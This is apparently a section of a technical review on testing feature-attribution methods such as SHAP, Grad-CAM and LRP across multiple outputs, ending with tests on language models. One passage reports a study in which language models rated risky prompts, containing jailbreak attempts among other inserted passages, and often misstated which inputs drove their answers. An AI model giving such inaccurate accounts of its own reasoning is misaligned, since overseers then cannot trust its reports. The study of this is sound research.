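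In *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) generally favour probabilities over logits. Their main argument is that, for a correctly classified input, the gradient of the true class's probability captures a feature's whole effect on the training loss, while the gradient of that class's logit alone does not. They think methods with vanishing gradients, such as Grad-CAM, may do better with logits, but that methods that add up gradients along a path, such as Integrated Gradients, should use probabilities.

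The experiments in *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) produced almost exactly the opposite result. Grad-CAM and its relatives performed better with probabilities, while methods in the Integrated Gradients family performed better with logits. Results for plain gradient methods varied. Lerma and Lucas rely mainly on mathematical arguments, so the benchmark is better evidence about performance, at least on the kind of task it contains. Logit explanations can still be misleading because of the shared-shift problem, even if they usually score well.

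The choice of measure can also decide such a comparison in advance. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) examines a method that performs better when it explains the class probability than when it explains the logit. The review considers this unsurprising, because all the original results used the class probability to measure success. Scoring both explanations on both the probability and the logit would be more informative.

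### Summaries and Shapley values for several outputs

Users who want to see every class at once can plot a line for each class, as Klein, Carvalho and colleagues (2023) do in *Improving Explainability of Disentangled Representations using Multipath-Attribution Mappings*. The plot adds features one by one, in order of their total absolute score over all the classes. Each line moves right if the feature raises that class's logit and left if it lowers it, and the class whose line ends farthest right is the prediction. In the three-feature model, x1 would come first, but the lines for A and B would move together at x1, so a reader could see that x1 doesn't separate A from B, which the single average doesn't show.

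SHAP extends easily to several outputs. It records the change in every output as it adds the features, so each feature gets a list of scores, one per output. For logits A, B and C, the lists are (3, 3, 0) for x1, (2, 0, 0) for x2 and (0, 1, 0) for x3. They add up to (5, 4, 0), which is the total change from the baseline.

*Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction* (Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues, 2026) proves that no rule can transfer credit between outputs and still count as a Shapley value. Any rule that satisfies the four Shapley axioms for the whole list of outputs must give the same result as running ordinary SHAP on each output separately. The axioms are completeness, linearity, symmetry (features with identical effects get identical scores) and a score of 0 for any feature the model ignores.

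To see why, suppose the outputs change by (4, 0) when x1 and x2 are both present, and otherwise don't change. Every other feature must get 0. The two features have identical effects, so they must get identical lists, and those lists must add up to (4, 0). Each therefore gets (2, 0), and none of the change in the first output can be credited to the second. Any model's behaviour is a sum of simple cases like this one, so linearity extends the result to all models.

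The theorem justifies what most SHAP users already do, but its scope is narrow. Biccari and colleagues stress that joint explanations are still possible if you give up one of the axioms. Averaging absolute scores gives one up, because the averages don't add up to the change in any output. The theorem also doesn't determine whether to explain logits, probabilities or differences. SHAP scores for logits convert directly into scores for A minus B, but not into scores for probabilities, because softmax isn't linear.

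*Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions* (2024) explains all the class probabilities together. Each feature's contribution is a set of proportions, one for each class. Instead of adding contributions, the method multiplies them class by class and rescales the results to sum to 1. In the three-feature model, x1's contribution is (0.488, 0.488, 0.024), which favours A and B equally over C. A feature with no effect would have equal proportions. Adding −3x1 to every logit leaves x1's contribution unchanged, so this explanation covers every class without the shared-shift problem. However, readers have to interpret a list of proportions for each feature, and to rank features they must also choose how to measure the size of a contribution.

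### One model for three outputs or three separate models

Biccari and colleagues also compared a joint neural network, which predicts age, sex and MetSCORE (a measure of metabolic risk), with three separate networks of similar design, one for each output. The data had 15,931 samples and 75 measurements, mostly from blood tests. R² is the share of variation that the model predicts, and the last column compares the SHAP importance rankings from the joint and separate networks.

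| Output | Joint network | Separate network | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | R² = 0.621 | R² = 0.653 | 0.95 |
| MetSCORE | R² = 0.812 | R² = 0.817 | 0.90 |
| Sex | 94.9% accuracy | 95.0% accuracy | 0.86 |

Training the joint network took 89 seconds, compared with 249 seconds for the other three together. Cosine similarity, which gives more weight to the largest scores, was between 0.97 and 0.99, so most of the disagreement was over less important features.

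This result is useful for deciding whether to train one model or three, since the joint network needed much less computation and was noticeably less accurate only on age. It doesn't test the theorem, because SHAP explained each output separately in both cases. It also can't show that SHAP's explanations of either network are correct. To judge whether a rank correlation of 0.86 is high, we would need to know how much the rankings change when the same network is retrained from a different random start.

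### When one output feeds into another

A classifier chain predicts its outputs in order and passes each prediction to the next classifier as an extra feature. *Shapley Chains* (Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that predicts obesity and then uses that prediction to help predict psoriasis. Exercise and diet might affect the psoriasis prediction only through obesity. In that case, applying SHAP to the psoriasis classifier alone assigns credit to the obesity prediction and none to exercise or diet.

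Shapley Chains passes this credit back to the original features:

indirect score = (obesity's score for psoriasis) × (the feature's share of the scores for obesity)

Suppose obesity contributes 0.3 to the psoriasis prediction, and exercise accounts for 40% of the total absolute score for obesity. Exercise then gets an indirect score of 0.12. In a longer chain, the method adds up the contributions along every route from the feature to the output.

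Because the shares use absolute values, the result can have the wrong sign. If exercise lowered the obesity prediction, its indirect effect on psoriasis should be negative, but the score would still be +0.12. Ayad and colleagues say that signed scores can be used instead. But positive and negative scores can cancel, and if the obesity scores add up to 0, calculating the shares means dividing by 0.

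The main demonstration of Shapley Chains uses a chain of logistic regressions to predict the logical functions "and", "or" and "xor" from two yes-or-no features. Xor is true when exactly one feature is true. A logistic regression can't learn xor from the two features alone, but it can from the predictions for "and" and "or". Shapley Chains gives both features indirect credit for xor, while SHAP on a separate xor classifier gives them none. When xor comes first in the chain, Shapley Chains also gives them none.

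The zero scores may describe the separate classifier correctly, since it can't compute xor, though Ayad and colleagues take them as evidence that SHAP misses contributions. The chain is a different model, so a fairer comparison would run SHAP on the whole chain, from the two original features to the xor output. With a chain that predicts xor correctly and a baseline averaged over the four possible inputs, each feature gets 0.25 when only the first is true. Ordinary SHAP can therefore include indirect effects when it explains the output of the whole chain. Shapley Chains adds a separation of direct from indirect credit.

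Ayad and colleagues also tested a chain that predicts sex, occupation and income on Adult-Income. Working hours contributed more to the occupation prediction indirectly than directly. Shapley Chains ranked employment type above capital gains, while SHAP ranked them the other way round. Ayad and colleagues say the Shapley Chains order makes more sense to them, but its plausibility doesn't show which order is more faithful.

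### What ExCIR's multi-output scores hide

Sengupta and colleagues define several ways to extend ExCIR to more than one output. The simplest takes a weighted average of a feature's scores across the outputs, with weights chosen in advance. The average doesn't show which output the feature relates to. With ten outputs and equal weights, a feature that scores 0.8 for one output and 0 for the rest averages 0.08, so it ranks below a feature that scores 0.1 for all ten.

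They also suggest weights based on canonical correlation to emphasise the outputs most closely related to the feature. However, the printed formula uses the feature's correlation with one combination of all the outputs, so every output gets the same weight and the result, after rescaling, is the equal average again.

Another version uses canonical correlation to choose a combination of outputs for each feature or group of features. The resulting ranking can hide the fact that every feature has a different target. If x1, x2 and x3 vary independently and by equal amounts, the best combinations in the three-feature model are:

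| Feature | Best combination of logits | Squared correlation |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | A + 4B | 0.92 |
| x2 | 10A − 9B | 0.82 |
| x3 | 13B − 9A | 0.27 |

A ranking by these correlations would put x1 first, but it wouldn't answer any question about A, or even about A and B. Squaring also removes the direction of the relationship. ExCIR's printed ratio doesn't measure correlation, so ExCIR may rank the features differently.

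The class-conditioned version can use a chosen class's logit alone, which makes the target clear but leaves out the other classes' logits. Adding the same amount to every logit can then change the result. For example, adding −3x1 to each one reduces x1's correlation with logit A from 0.83 to 0. Sengupta and colleagues' claim that this version is unaffected by changes within the logit space therefore can't be true in general when the target is one logit. Adding a constant to a class's scores doesn't change the result of the 2025 formula, but adding an amount that varies between inputs can.

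The class-conditioned version can also use a canonical combination that must "include" the chosen class. The definition sets no minimum weight for that class, so a score labelled as an explanation of class A could depend mostly on class B. Anyone using this version should publish the weights with the ranking.

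## Test the explanation across several outputs

When a model has several outputs, a tester can check an explainer without changing the input or the model. If two outputs depend on different features, their explanations should differ. If the tester mixes the outputs, the scores should change in a way the tester can calculate in advance. An explainer can pass either check and fail the other.

### Explain two classes and compare the results

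Class sensitivity is the degree to which an explanation changes when the tester asks about a different class of the same input. To measure it:

1. Choose two classes and explain the logit of each for the same input, with the same settings.
2. Measure how similar the two sets of scores are, for instance by their correlation or by the share of top-ranked features they have in common.
3. Repeat over many inputs.

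In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) compared explanation maps for an image's correct class with maps for a random class, using 200 images. They measured similarity with the structural similarity index, on which identical maps score 1. They mainly studied methods that pass scores back through a network by modified rules instead of computing the ordinary gradient. Most of these methods, including guided backpropagation, scored very close to 1. In one example, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost the same. The remaining methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

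*Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2020) compares the saliency maps for the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring classes, because these classes are unlikely to rely on the same parts of an image. The table gives the average correlation between the two maps over two photograph datasets and two networks.

| Method | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.99 |
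| Integrated Gradients | 0.516 |
| Gradient | 0.461 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.013 |
| Occlusion (covers one square at a time) | −0.099 |
| RISE (hides random parts of the image) | −0.239 |

A correlation of 0.99 is hard to defend for two such different classes. A low correlation proves much less, and Li and colleagues call it only a necessary condition. Random scores would also pass this test, as they do the randomisation tests.

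Negative correlations can also be misleading. When the tester explains softmax probabilities for a two-class model, whatever raises one probability lowers the other by the same amount. The SHAP scores for the two classes are then exact opposites, with a correlation of −1, even if the two logits depend on the same features. The tester can avoid this by explaining the logits instead.

The lowest-scoring class can also be a poor choice. In the three-feature model, that class is C. Every feature scores 0 for C, so the correlation with A's scores is undefined.

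### Why some methods give every class the same map

Sixt and colleagues explain mathematically why the maps are nearly identical. Their clearest case is a rule used in some versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that divides a class's logit among the units of each layer in turn, working back to the pixels.

1. Start at the output, with the chosen class's logit as the total relevance.
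2. For each unit, find the units in the layer below that raised its value, and ignore those that lowered it.
3. Divide the unit's relevance among them in proportion to how much each one contributed.
4. Repeat for every layer down to the input.

The class affects only the starting point. The shares in step 3 depend on the network and the image, so they are the same for every class. They are also never negative, so each layer averages the relevance it receives, and repeated averaging removes differences.

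Suppose every layer has two units, and each unit passes 60% of its relevance to the unit directly below and 40% to the other. Class A starts with all its relevance on the left unit and class B with all of it on the right.

| Layers passed | Class A (left, right) | Class B (left, right) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.48, 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.504, 0.496 | 0.496, 0.504 |

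After three layers, the two classes have almost the same map. Each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1. A rank-1 matrix turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector. People rescale saliency maps before displaying them, so the size of the multiple makes no visible difference, though a negative multiple reverses the map's sign.

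Negative shares can prevent this. If the right unit passed −40% to the left instead of 40%, A would give (0.6, 0.4) after one layer and B would give (−0.4, 0.6). These vectors are at right angles and would stay that way through any number of further layers. But a common version of LRP that includes negative shares, weighting positive contributions by 2 and negative ones by 1, still converged in the experiments.

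DeepLIFT was the only modified method that didn't converge. It explains the difference between an input's activations and those of a reference input. It tracks positive and negative contributions separately, but a negative weight can turn one into the other. When Sixt and colleagues prevented this, DeepLIFT converged too, which is good evidence that they had found the right cause.

Guided backpropagation fails for a related reason, though the proof doesn't cover it: it discards negative values during the backward pass. Sixt and colleagues also confirmed that a bug in Adebayo and colleagues' original weight-randomisation experiment had kept guided backpropagation's maps identical even after the early layers became random. The method still failed when they randomised only later layers.

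Several researchers had noticed the lack of class sensitivity and tried to fix it by subtracting one class's map from another's. Sixt and colleagues object that subtraction does not remove the convergence. If two maps are nearly identical, their difference is small, and rescaling it for display can make it look like strong evidence.

### Similar explanations can be correct

In the three-feature model, the scores for x1, x2 and x3 are 3, 2 and 0 for logit A, and 3, 0 and 1 for logit B. Feature x1 ranks first for both classes, so a test that compared only the top feature would find complete overlap. The classes share one of their top two features, and their scores have a correlation of 0.5. A tester who expected the explanations for the two classes to differ might reject these, even though every score is right.

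High similarity can therefore mean that the explainer ignores the class or that the classes share evidence. The tester can distinguish these cases by changing features and recording both logits. Setting x2 to 0 lowers A by 2 and doesn't change B, while setting x3 to 0 lowers B by 1 and doesn't change A. Even if A and B share other evidence, an explainer that gave each feature the same score for both classes would be wrong about at least one of them.

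To rule out shared evidence another way, Sixt and colleagues started from two random relevance vectors at the final layer and measured how closely they aligned as each method passed them back through the network. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, reached at least 0.99 for every modified method except DeepLIFT. Random vectors don't represent classes, so the model's use of common features can't explain the alignment. This check works only for explainers that pass scores back through a network, not for SHAP or LIME.

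### Generate features with a known answer

In ordinary photographs, nobody knows how much evidence two classes share. In *Do Explanations Explain?*, Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022) avoid this problem by using the network to create the test images. They start with an image of random noise and optimise a small patch until it activates a chosen class, keeping the network's weights fixed.

For one test, they generate a patch for class a that leaves class b alone. If Φ_b is the output for class b, the optimisation minimises:

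(loss for activating a) + (Φ_b with the patch − Φ_b without it)²

A good explainer should highlight the patch when explaining class a but not when explaining class b. Another test uses two patches in the image, one for each class, with a penalty for any effect of either patch on the other's class. The explanation should then move from one patch to the other when the tester changes the class being explained.

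Lower values are better on both measures. The two-patch measure is 0 if the explanation moves completely and 1 if it stays the same. For the one-patch test, Khakzar and colleagues divide the average score inside the patch by the average outside it, then correlate the two classes' ratios across many images.

| Method | Two patches | One patch |
|---|---|---|
| Extremal Perturbation | 0.039 | 0.759 |
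| Grad-CAM | 0.176 | 0.050 |
| Information bottleneck attribution | 0.191 | 0.295 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.344 | 0.759 |
| Gradient | 0.469 | 0.684 |
| DeepSHAP (an approximation of SHAP for neural networks) | 0.507 | 0.934 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.555 | 0.979 |
| FullGrad (combines gradients and biases from every layer) | 0.931 | 0.951 |

Extremal Perturbation looks for the smallest region that preserves a class's output. It does very well when each class has its own patch, but poorly when only one patch is present. Khakzar and colleagues suggest that methods based on removing features may select the only predictive region in the image, even if that region predicts another class.

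The one-patch measure may exaggerate this fault, because correlation doesn't depend on the ratios' overall scale. If an explainer's ratios were 10, 20 and 30 for class a and 1, 2 and 3 for class b, the correlation would be 1, even though the patch stood out ten times as much for class a.

The optimisation pushes the patch's total effect on class b towards 0, but individual pixels may still have effects that cancel. If one pixel raises b by 2 and another lowers it by 2, a faithful pixel-level explanation should give both large scores. The test is therefore more reliable for checking which region a method highlights than for checking its individual pixel scores. It is still a fairer test of class sensitivity than comparing two classes on ordinary photographs, because the tester has at least tried to make the classes depend on different regions.

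### Compare the two most likely classes

Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, tested six methods from the Grad-CAM family on ordinary photographs. For each of four networks trained on ImageNet, they sampled 1,000 images and kept those the network classified correctly. For each remaining image, they explained the network's two most likely classes, took the highest-scoring 5% of pixels from each map, and calculated the share the two sets had in common.

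A method passed if a one-sided statistical test (the Wilcoxon signed-rank test) showed that its median overlap was below 50%.

| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASE | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Score-CAM | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| Grad-CAM++ | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| LayerCAM | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Grad-CAM | fail | pass | fail | fail |
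| Ablation-CAM | fail | pass | fail | fail |

The five existing methods passed in 10 of 20 cases, but in only 5 of the 15 that didn't involve DenseNet. The threshold is lenient, since two random sets of 5% of the pixels would overlap by about 5%. A pass therefore shows only that the maps aren't mostly the same.

A failure is harder to interpret. The two most likely classes are often similar, such as two breeds of terrier, and most ImageNet photographs show one main object. So both classes may depend on the same parts of that object, just as A and B both depend on x1. Grad-CAM's results elsewhere suggest that this matters.

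| Study | Classes compared | Grad-CAM result |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | highest and lowest | correlation of 0.013 |
| Khakzar and colleagues | two classes with separate patches | 0.176, where 1 is no change |
| Williamson and colleagues | highest and second-highest | failed on three of four networks |

Grad-CAM can separate classes that have different evidence, so its failures on the top two classes probably reflect shared evidence at least in part.

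The result also depended on which layer the methods explained, so shared evidence isn't the whole explanation. Williamson and colleagues repeated the DenseNet test on the same network and classes, using the final normalisation layer instead of the last convolutional layer. This time only CASE and Score-CAM passed. They argue that the convolutional layer works better because few of its channels are active and those are specific to particular classes. But that layer supplies only 32 of the 1,920 channels that reach DenseNet-201's classifier, so maps based on it leave out most of the evidence. The passes on DenseNet may therefore reflect this omission more than the quality of the explainers.

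CASE, the method they propose, passes everywhere because it removes shared evidence by design. It finds the three classes that the network most often confuses with the target, averages their gradients, and subtracts the part of the target's gradient that points in the same direction:

new gradient = g − [(g · c) / (c · c)] × c

Here g is the gradient for the target class and c is the average gradient for the confused classes. CASE applies this to a layer's activations, but the same calculation also works on the inputs of the three-feature model. With A as the target and B as the only confused class, g is (3, 2, 0), c is (3, 0, 1), and the result is (0.3, 2, −0.9). Feature x1 goes from having the largest absolute value to having the smallest.

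That usefully answers "why A rather than B?", but it no longer explains logit A. Methods score better on the test when overlap is low, and CASE subtracts overlap, so its success is weak evidence that it is more faithful. Williamson and colleagues therefore also masked the highest-scoring 5% of pixels and measured the loss of confidence. CASE did about as well as the others on DenseNet and ResNet, and beat two of them on ConvNeXt. They write that three methods did significantly better than CASE on VGG, but their figures support this for only two, LayerCAM and Score-CAM. Masking the pixels chosen by the third, Grad-CAM++, lowered confidence by 0.102, less than the 0.132 for CASE.

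### What should change when the outputs are mixed

Output remixing replaces a model's outputs with combinations of them. For example, a tester could replace logits A and B with their sum and their difference. No information is lost, because anyone can recover A and B from the new outputs. The table gives the SHAP scores before and after remixing.

| Output | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 0 |
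| B | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| A + B | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| A − B | 0 | 2 | −1 |

The feature ranking should reverse here when A − B replaces B, even though the model hasn't changed. The ranking for B is x1, x3, x2, and the ranking by size for A − B is x2, x3, x1. An explainer that still put x1 first would be wrong, because x1 has no effect on A − B.

The scores should mix in the same way as the outputs. Let S be a table of scores with a row for each feature and a column for each output, and let M be the matrix that mixes the outputs. Then the scores for the new outputs should be:

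S′ = S × M

This follows from linearity, which SHAP, the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients satisfy. The tester explains the mixed outputs from scratch, using the same baseline and the same random samples, and compares the results with S × M. A mismatch may come from sampling error, an inconsistent baseline, or a step that discards signs. Grad-CAM, for instance, satisfies the equation only before its final step, which sets negative values to 0.

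By contrast, some summaries describe the whole output space rather than a particular output. One example is the squared correlation between each feature and the combination of outputs that correlates best with it. For the three-feature model, these values stay the same when A + B and A − B replace A and B, because every combination of the old outputs is also a combination of the new ones.

The usual SHAP summary, the average absolute score, doesn't have this property. Over A and B, it gives x1, x2 and x3 scores of 3, 1 and 0.5. If the tester replaces the two logits with A − B and A − 0.9B, the averages become 0.15, 2 and 0.95, and x1 drops from first to last. The average depends on which outputs the tester lists, so it shouldn't be presented as a property of the whole output space.

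### The results on handwritten digits

Sengupta and colleagues tested remixing on a classifier of handwritten digits. Each image has 64 pixels, and the model has ten logits and a test accuracy of 96.1%. They ranked the pixels with multi-output ExCIR, multiplied the logits by a matrix M, and ranked the pixels again.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Kendall rank correlation | 0.91 |
| Overlap of the top 8 pixels | 0.88 |
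| Overlap of the top 10 pixels | 0.85 |

Kendall's rank correlation is the share of feature pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in the opposite order. If there are no ties, a value of 0.91 means that about 4.5% of the pairs, or 91 of 2,016, are in opposite order. An overlap of 0.88 corresponds to seven shared pixels out of the top eight.

These figures look like evidence of a robust explanation, but most of the stability follows from the formula. For each pixel, Sengupta and colleagues calculate a combination of the logits:

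v = Y (Σ + λI)⁻¹ c

Y contains the logits for every image, Σ contains their variances and covariances, c contains the covariances between the pixel and each logit, and I is the identity matrix. The number λ keeps the calculation stable. If λ is 0, mixing the logits has no effect on v, because M cancels:

YM (MᵀΣM)⁻¹ Mᵀc = Y Σ⁻¹ c

Every pixel keeps the same combination of logits for every image, so any score calculated from that combination also stays the same. It would stay the same even if the tester had shuffled the pixel's values first. The rank correlation should therefore be exactly 1, but it was only 0.91. A positive λ could explain the difference, since M then no longer cancels in general. Either way, the result provides little evidence about whether the ranking is correct.

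The target of the ranking is also unclear. Sengupta and colleagues label the results as class-conditioned, but the formula for v doesn't refer to a class. Stability is the right requirement if 0.91 describes one ranking for all ten logits together, but it could be a fault if 0.91 describes rankings for individual classes.

They prove that rankings change little when M roughly preserves the variances and covariances of the outputs. The result can't hold for explanations of individual outputs. Suppose two logits have equal variances and M swaps them. The variances and covariances stay the same, but the explanation of the first logit should become the explanation of the second.

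They also claim that the score for a weighted average of classes always lies between the scores for the separate classes, but this is false under the printed formula. For example, if a feature has mean 0 and two outputs have means 2 and −2, all with variance 1, the feature scores 0.5 for each output. The average of the outputs has mean 0, so the feature scores 0 for it.

Elsewhere, Sengupta and colleagues report a "remix-invariance" of 0.81 for ExCIR and 0.72 for SHAP, also on the digits. These scores and the 0.91 all use Kendall's correlation, but they apparently come from different measurements. The 0.91 comes from remixed outputs, while the caption of the graph matching the other scores refers to remixed inputs. Mixing inputs combines pixels, which changes the features themselves. The difference between ExCIR's 0.91 and 0.81 also suggests that the procedures differed, so the 0.91 shouldn't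 be compared with SHAP's 0.72.

Even if the label is wrong and both figures come from mixing outputs, SHAP's lower value isn't a defect. In the three-feature model, replacing A and B with their sum and difference leaves the ranking for the first output unchanged and reverses the ranking for the second. The two rank correlations are 1 and −1, which average to 0, although every SHAP score is correct.

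### A ranking can pass by ignoring the classes

The remixing test is easy to pass for an explanation that doesn't depend on which output the tester asks about.

| Explanation | A compared with B | After replacing A and B with A + B and A − B |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP scores for each output | different | ranking for the second output reverses |
| Squared correlations with the best combinations | identical | unchanged |
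| Features in alphabetical order | identical | unchanged |

The squared correlations validly summarize which features the outputs reflect. But someone who used them to explain A and then B would give the same explanation both times, and would miss that x2 affects only A and x3 affects only B. The alphabetical list is also the same for both outputs, even though it contains no information about the model.

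Sengupta and colleagues also show maps for individual digits, which highlight the straight stroke of a 1 and the curves of an 8 and a 9. These maps differ between classes, but so would average pictures of each digit, which can be made without a model. A stronger test would change the pixels that rank high for 8 but low for 9, and check whether the logit for 8 moves more than the logit for 9.

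## Run the tests on language models

Testing a language model requires deciding what counts as the output and what counts as a feature, which is rarely necessary for a table of sensor readings. The model reads text as tokens (words or parts of words) and gives a logit to every token in its vocabulary, which can contain hundreds of thousands. The explanation may be a list of reasons that the model writes itself, or a set of scores for features inside the model that have no obvious names or units.

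### Test the reasons a model gives

When a language model lists the facts that most influenced its answer, that list is a feature ranking, and testers can check it like any other. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues checked such rankings on two tasks in *Necessary or Sufficient?* (September 2026).

- In the adviser task, the model read a client profile with 18 features, such as age, income and financial goals, and recommended one of 13 financial advisers.
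- In the monitoring task, it read an ordinary request with three or four risky passages added, such as a jailbreak attempt or a request for illegal advice, and rated the risk from 1 to 5.

Each task had 100 synthetic inputs. The model also had to rank the three features that influenced it most, choosing from a fixed list of names. The fixed list made the answers testable. When models could use their own words, 93% of the positions in the adviser rankings changed on a repeated query, partly because a paraphrase counted as a change. With fixed names, 24% changed.

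The test then worked as follows.

1. For necessity, change one feature and leave the rest alone. In the adviser task, Pawar and colleagues swapped the value for a very different valid one. In the monitoring task, they deleted the risky passage.
2. For sufficiency, keep one feature. They marked the client's other 17 features as unknown, or deleted the other risky passages. The list of advisers and the ordinary request stayed in place.
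3. Run each altered input three times and compute:

Necessity = (valid runs with a different answer) / (valid runs)

Sufficiency = (valid runs with the original answer) / (valid runs)

4. Compare the stated order with the order of the scores, and check whether any feature the model left out scored higher than the weakest one it named.

If changing the client's age led to a different adviser in two of three runs, age would have a necessity of 0.67. The table averages the results over eight models, by Pawar and colleagues' count, from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families.

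| Measure | Adviser task | Monitoring task |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with necessity | 0.349 | 0.431 |
| Rank correlation with sufficiency | 0.354 | 0.580 |
| Stronger feature left out, by necessity | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| Stronger feature left out, by sufficiency | 58.1% | 8.9% |

The eight include only five distinct models, because GPT-5.4 appears four times with different amounts of reasoning. Weighting the five models equally lowers the adviser task's sufficiency correlation to 0.304 and changes the other correlations by less than 0.02.

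With three features and no ties, a rank correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, so averages between 0.35 and 0.58 mean the stated order is better than chance but often wrong.

The omission rates also need a comparison with chance. Three features drawn at random from 18 would be the strongest three once in 816 draws, so without ties a random choice would almost always leave out a feature stronger than one it included. The models did much better. In the monitoring task, a model that names three of the passages present can leave out at most one. If half the prompts contained four passages and the model chose three at random, it would leave out a passage stronger than one it named in 37.5% of prompts, again without ties. The observed 25.8% isn't far below this, so the monitoring results are less impressive than they look.

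The scores are also coarse, because three valid runs can give only four values. Picking the highest-scoring of 15 unnamed features favours any that scored high by luck.

Part of the disagreement comes from how the question was worded. Pawar and colleagues told the models to consider both whether changing a feature would change the outcome (necessity) and whether the feature alone would determine it (sufficiency), then asked for a single ranking. In the adviser task, the necessity and sufficiency orders of the named features had average correlations of only 0.18 to 0.35, depending on the model, so no single ranking could match both well. Asking for a separate ranking for each would be a fairer test.

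More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 choose features, but it improved their order only up to medium effort. In the adviser task, the share of responses that left out a feature with higher sufficiency fell from 76% with no reasoning to 40% with the most. The correlation between the stated order and necessity rose from 0.194 to 0.452 at medium effort, then dropped to 0.353.

Across the monitoring prompts, jailbreak attempts appeared most often in the models' explanations, but harmful requests had the highest necessity and sufficiency. Counting the stated reasons would mislead a reviewer about what drives the risk ratings.

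The size of the change matters here, as it did for speed and brake pressure. In a check with two Claude models, replacing the first-named risky passage with one from a different category changed the rating in 71% of runs. Replacing it with another passage from the same category changed the rating in 31% of runs, and same-category replacements of the second- and third-named passages gave almost the same figure. The order in which the passages were named therefore didn't predict the effect of small changes. A one-point difference in the rating counted as a change, so a tester should also rerun the unaltered prompt to see how often the rating changes by itself.

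### Features inside the model

At each layer, a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A single number rarely has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the list as a sum of a few directions, chosen from a much larger set. Each direction is a feature, and its activation is the amount of that direction in the sum. For example, one feature might be active mainly on words of praise.

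A tester can change these features while the model runs. Ablation sets a feature's activation to 0, which is a necessity test with a baseline of 0. Steering adds some amount of the feature's direction to the model's activations, just as a counterfactual sanity check adds 10 km/h to a speed. In both cases, the rest of the model runs on the altered activations.

The explanation being tested often describes a probe rather than the language model itself. A probe is a small classifier that predicts something, such as whether a film review is positive, from the language model's activations. An explainer can score the features by their effect on the probe, but people tend to read the scores as explaining the language model.

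### Test the probe's explanation on the probe first

A probe given only x2 and x4 can predict logit A perfectly by computing 3x4 + 2x2, even though the original model ignores x4, which is a copy of x1. With a baseline of 0, SHAP correctly gives x4 a score of 3 for the probe. Setting x4 to 0 lowers the probe's output by 3 but doesn't change the original model's output.

Testing SHAP's scores on the probe before the original language model helps locate the cause of a mismatch. If the scores don't match the probe's responses, the explainer or the comparison is wrong. If they match the probe's responses but not the language model's, the two models use the features differently. In that second case, a tester who tried only the language model would wrongly conclude that SHAP had failed.

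*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, October 2026) ran its tests directly on a language model. The study used GPT-2 Small, an early model with 124 million parameters, and an autoencoder with 32,768 features. Xie and Al-Moubayed trained a linear probe and a small neural network to predict the sentiment of film reviews, and explained both with SHAP. They then steered 116 features one at a time and recorded the change in the language model's logit for "wonderful" minus its logit for "awful".

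The table gives the rank correlations between the scores and these changes. "Size" ignores signs and "direction" keeps them.

| Score | Linear probe, size | Linear probe, direction | Network probe, size | Network probe, direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, averaged over reviews | 0.256 | −0.054 | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Probe weight | 0.096 | 0.410 | −0.011 | no sign |

Only 0.256, 0.410 and 0.279 were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a version of gradient × input agreed with each other much better on the network probe, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between explainers is no substitute for an intervention. That conclusion is correct and expected, since all three methods explained the same probe.

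The results are less informative about SHAP itself. For a linear probe, a feature's SHAP score is its weight times the difference between its activation and its average activation in a background sample. Setting the feature to that average changes the probe's output by exactly the score, so SHAP is guaranteed to pass on the probe, and any mismatch with GPT-2 must come from something other than SHAP.

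One source is the averaging. Xie and Al-Moubayed average each feature's signed SHAP score over 2,000 reviews, which for a linear probe gives:

average score = weight × (average activation in the reviews − average activation in the background)

Both samples come from the same dataset, so the two averages differ only by chance. Suppose a feature has a weight of 2 and an average activation of 0.52 in the reviews. If its average in the background sample is 0.50, the score is 0.04, but if it is 0.54, the score is −0.04. Steering the feature upwards raises the probe's output either way. The sign of the averaged score is therefore mostly noise, and we should expect a directional correlation near 0. The probe's weight is the right prediction for steering, and it did much better, at 0.410.

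The same problem affects the finding that SHAP scores for single reviews predict direction better than averaged scores do. All 100 reviews share one background sample, so testing them doesn't show whether the finding would hold with a different one.

The comparison of effect sizes usefully controls for whether features are active, since ablating an inactive feature changes nothing and single-review scores largely reflect which features are active. Among active features only, the averaged scores did better, with a correlation of 0.371 against 0.077 for the single-review scores. When inactive features were included, the single-review scores looked far better. For the network probe, their correlation was 0.345, against −0.223 for the averaged scores.

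Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited the reviews so that they would know what had changed. They either deleted a review's only sentiment word or appended a short clause containing one. They then checked whether SHAP scored the features whose activations had changed higher than randomly chosen ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, single-review SHAP scored 0.792 for insertions and 0.520 for deletions.

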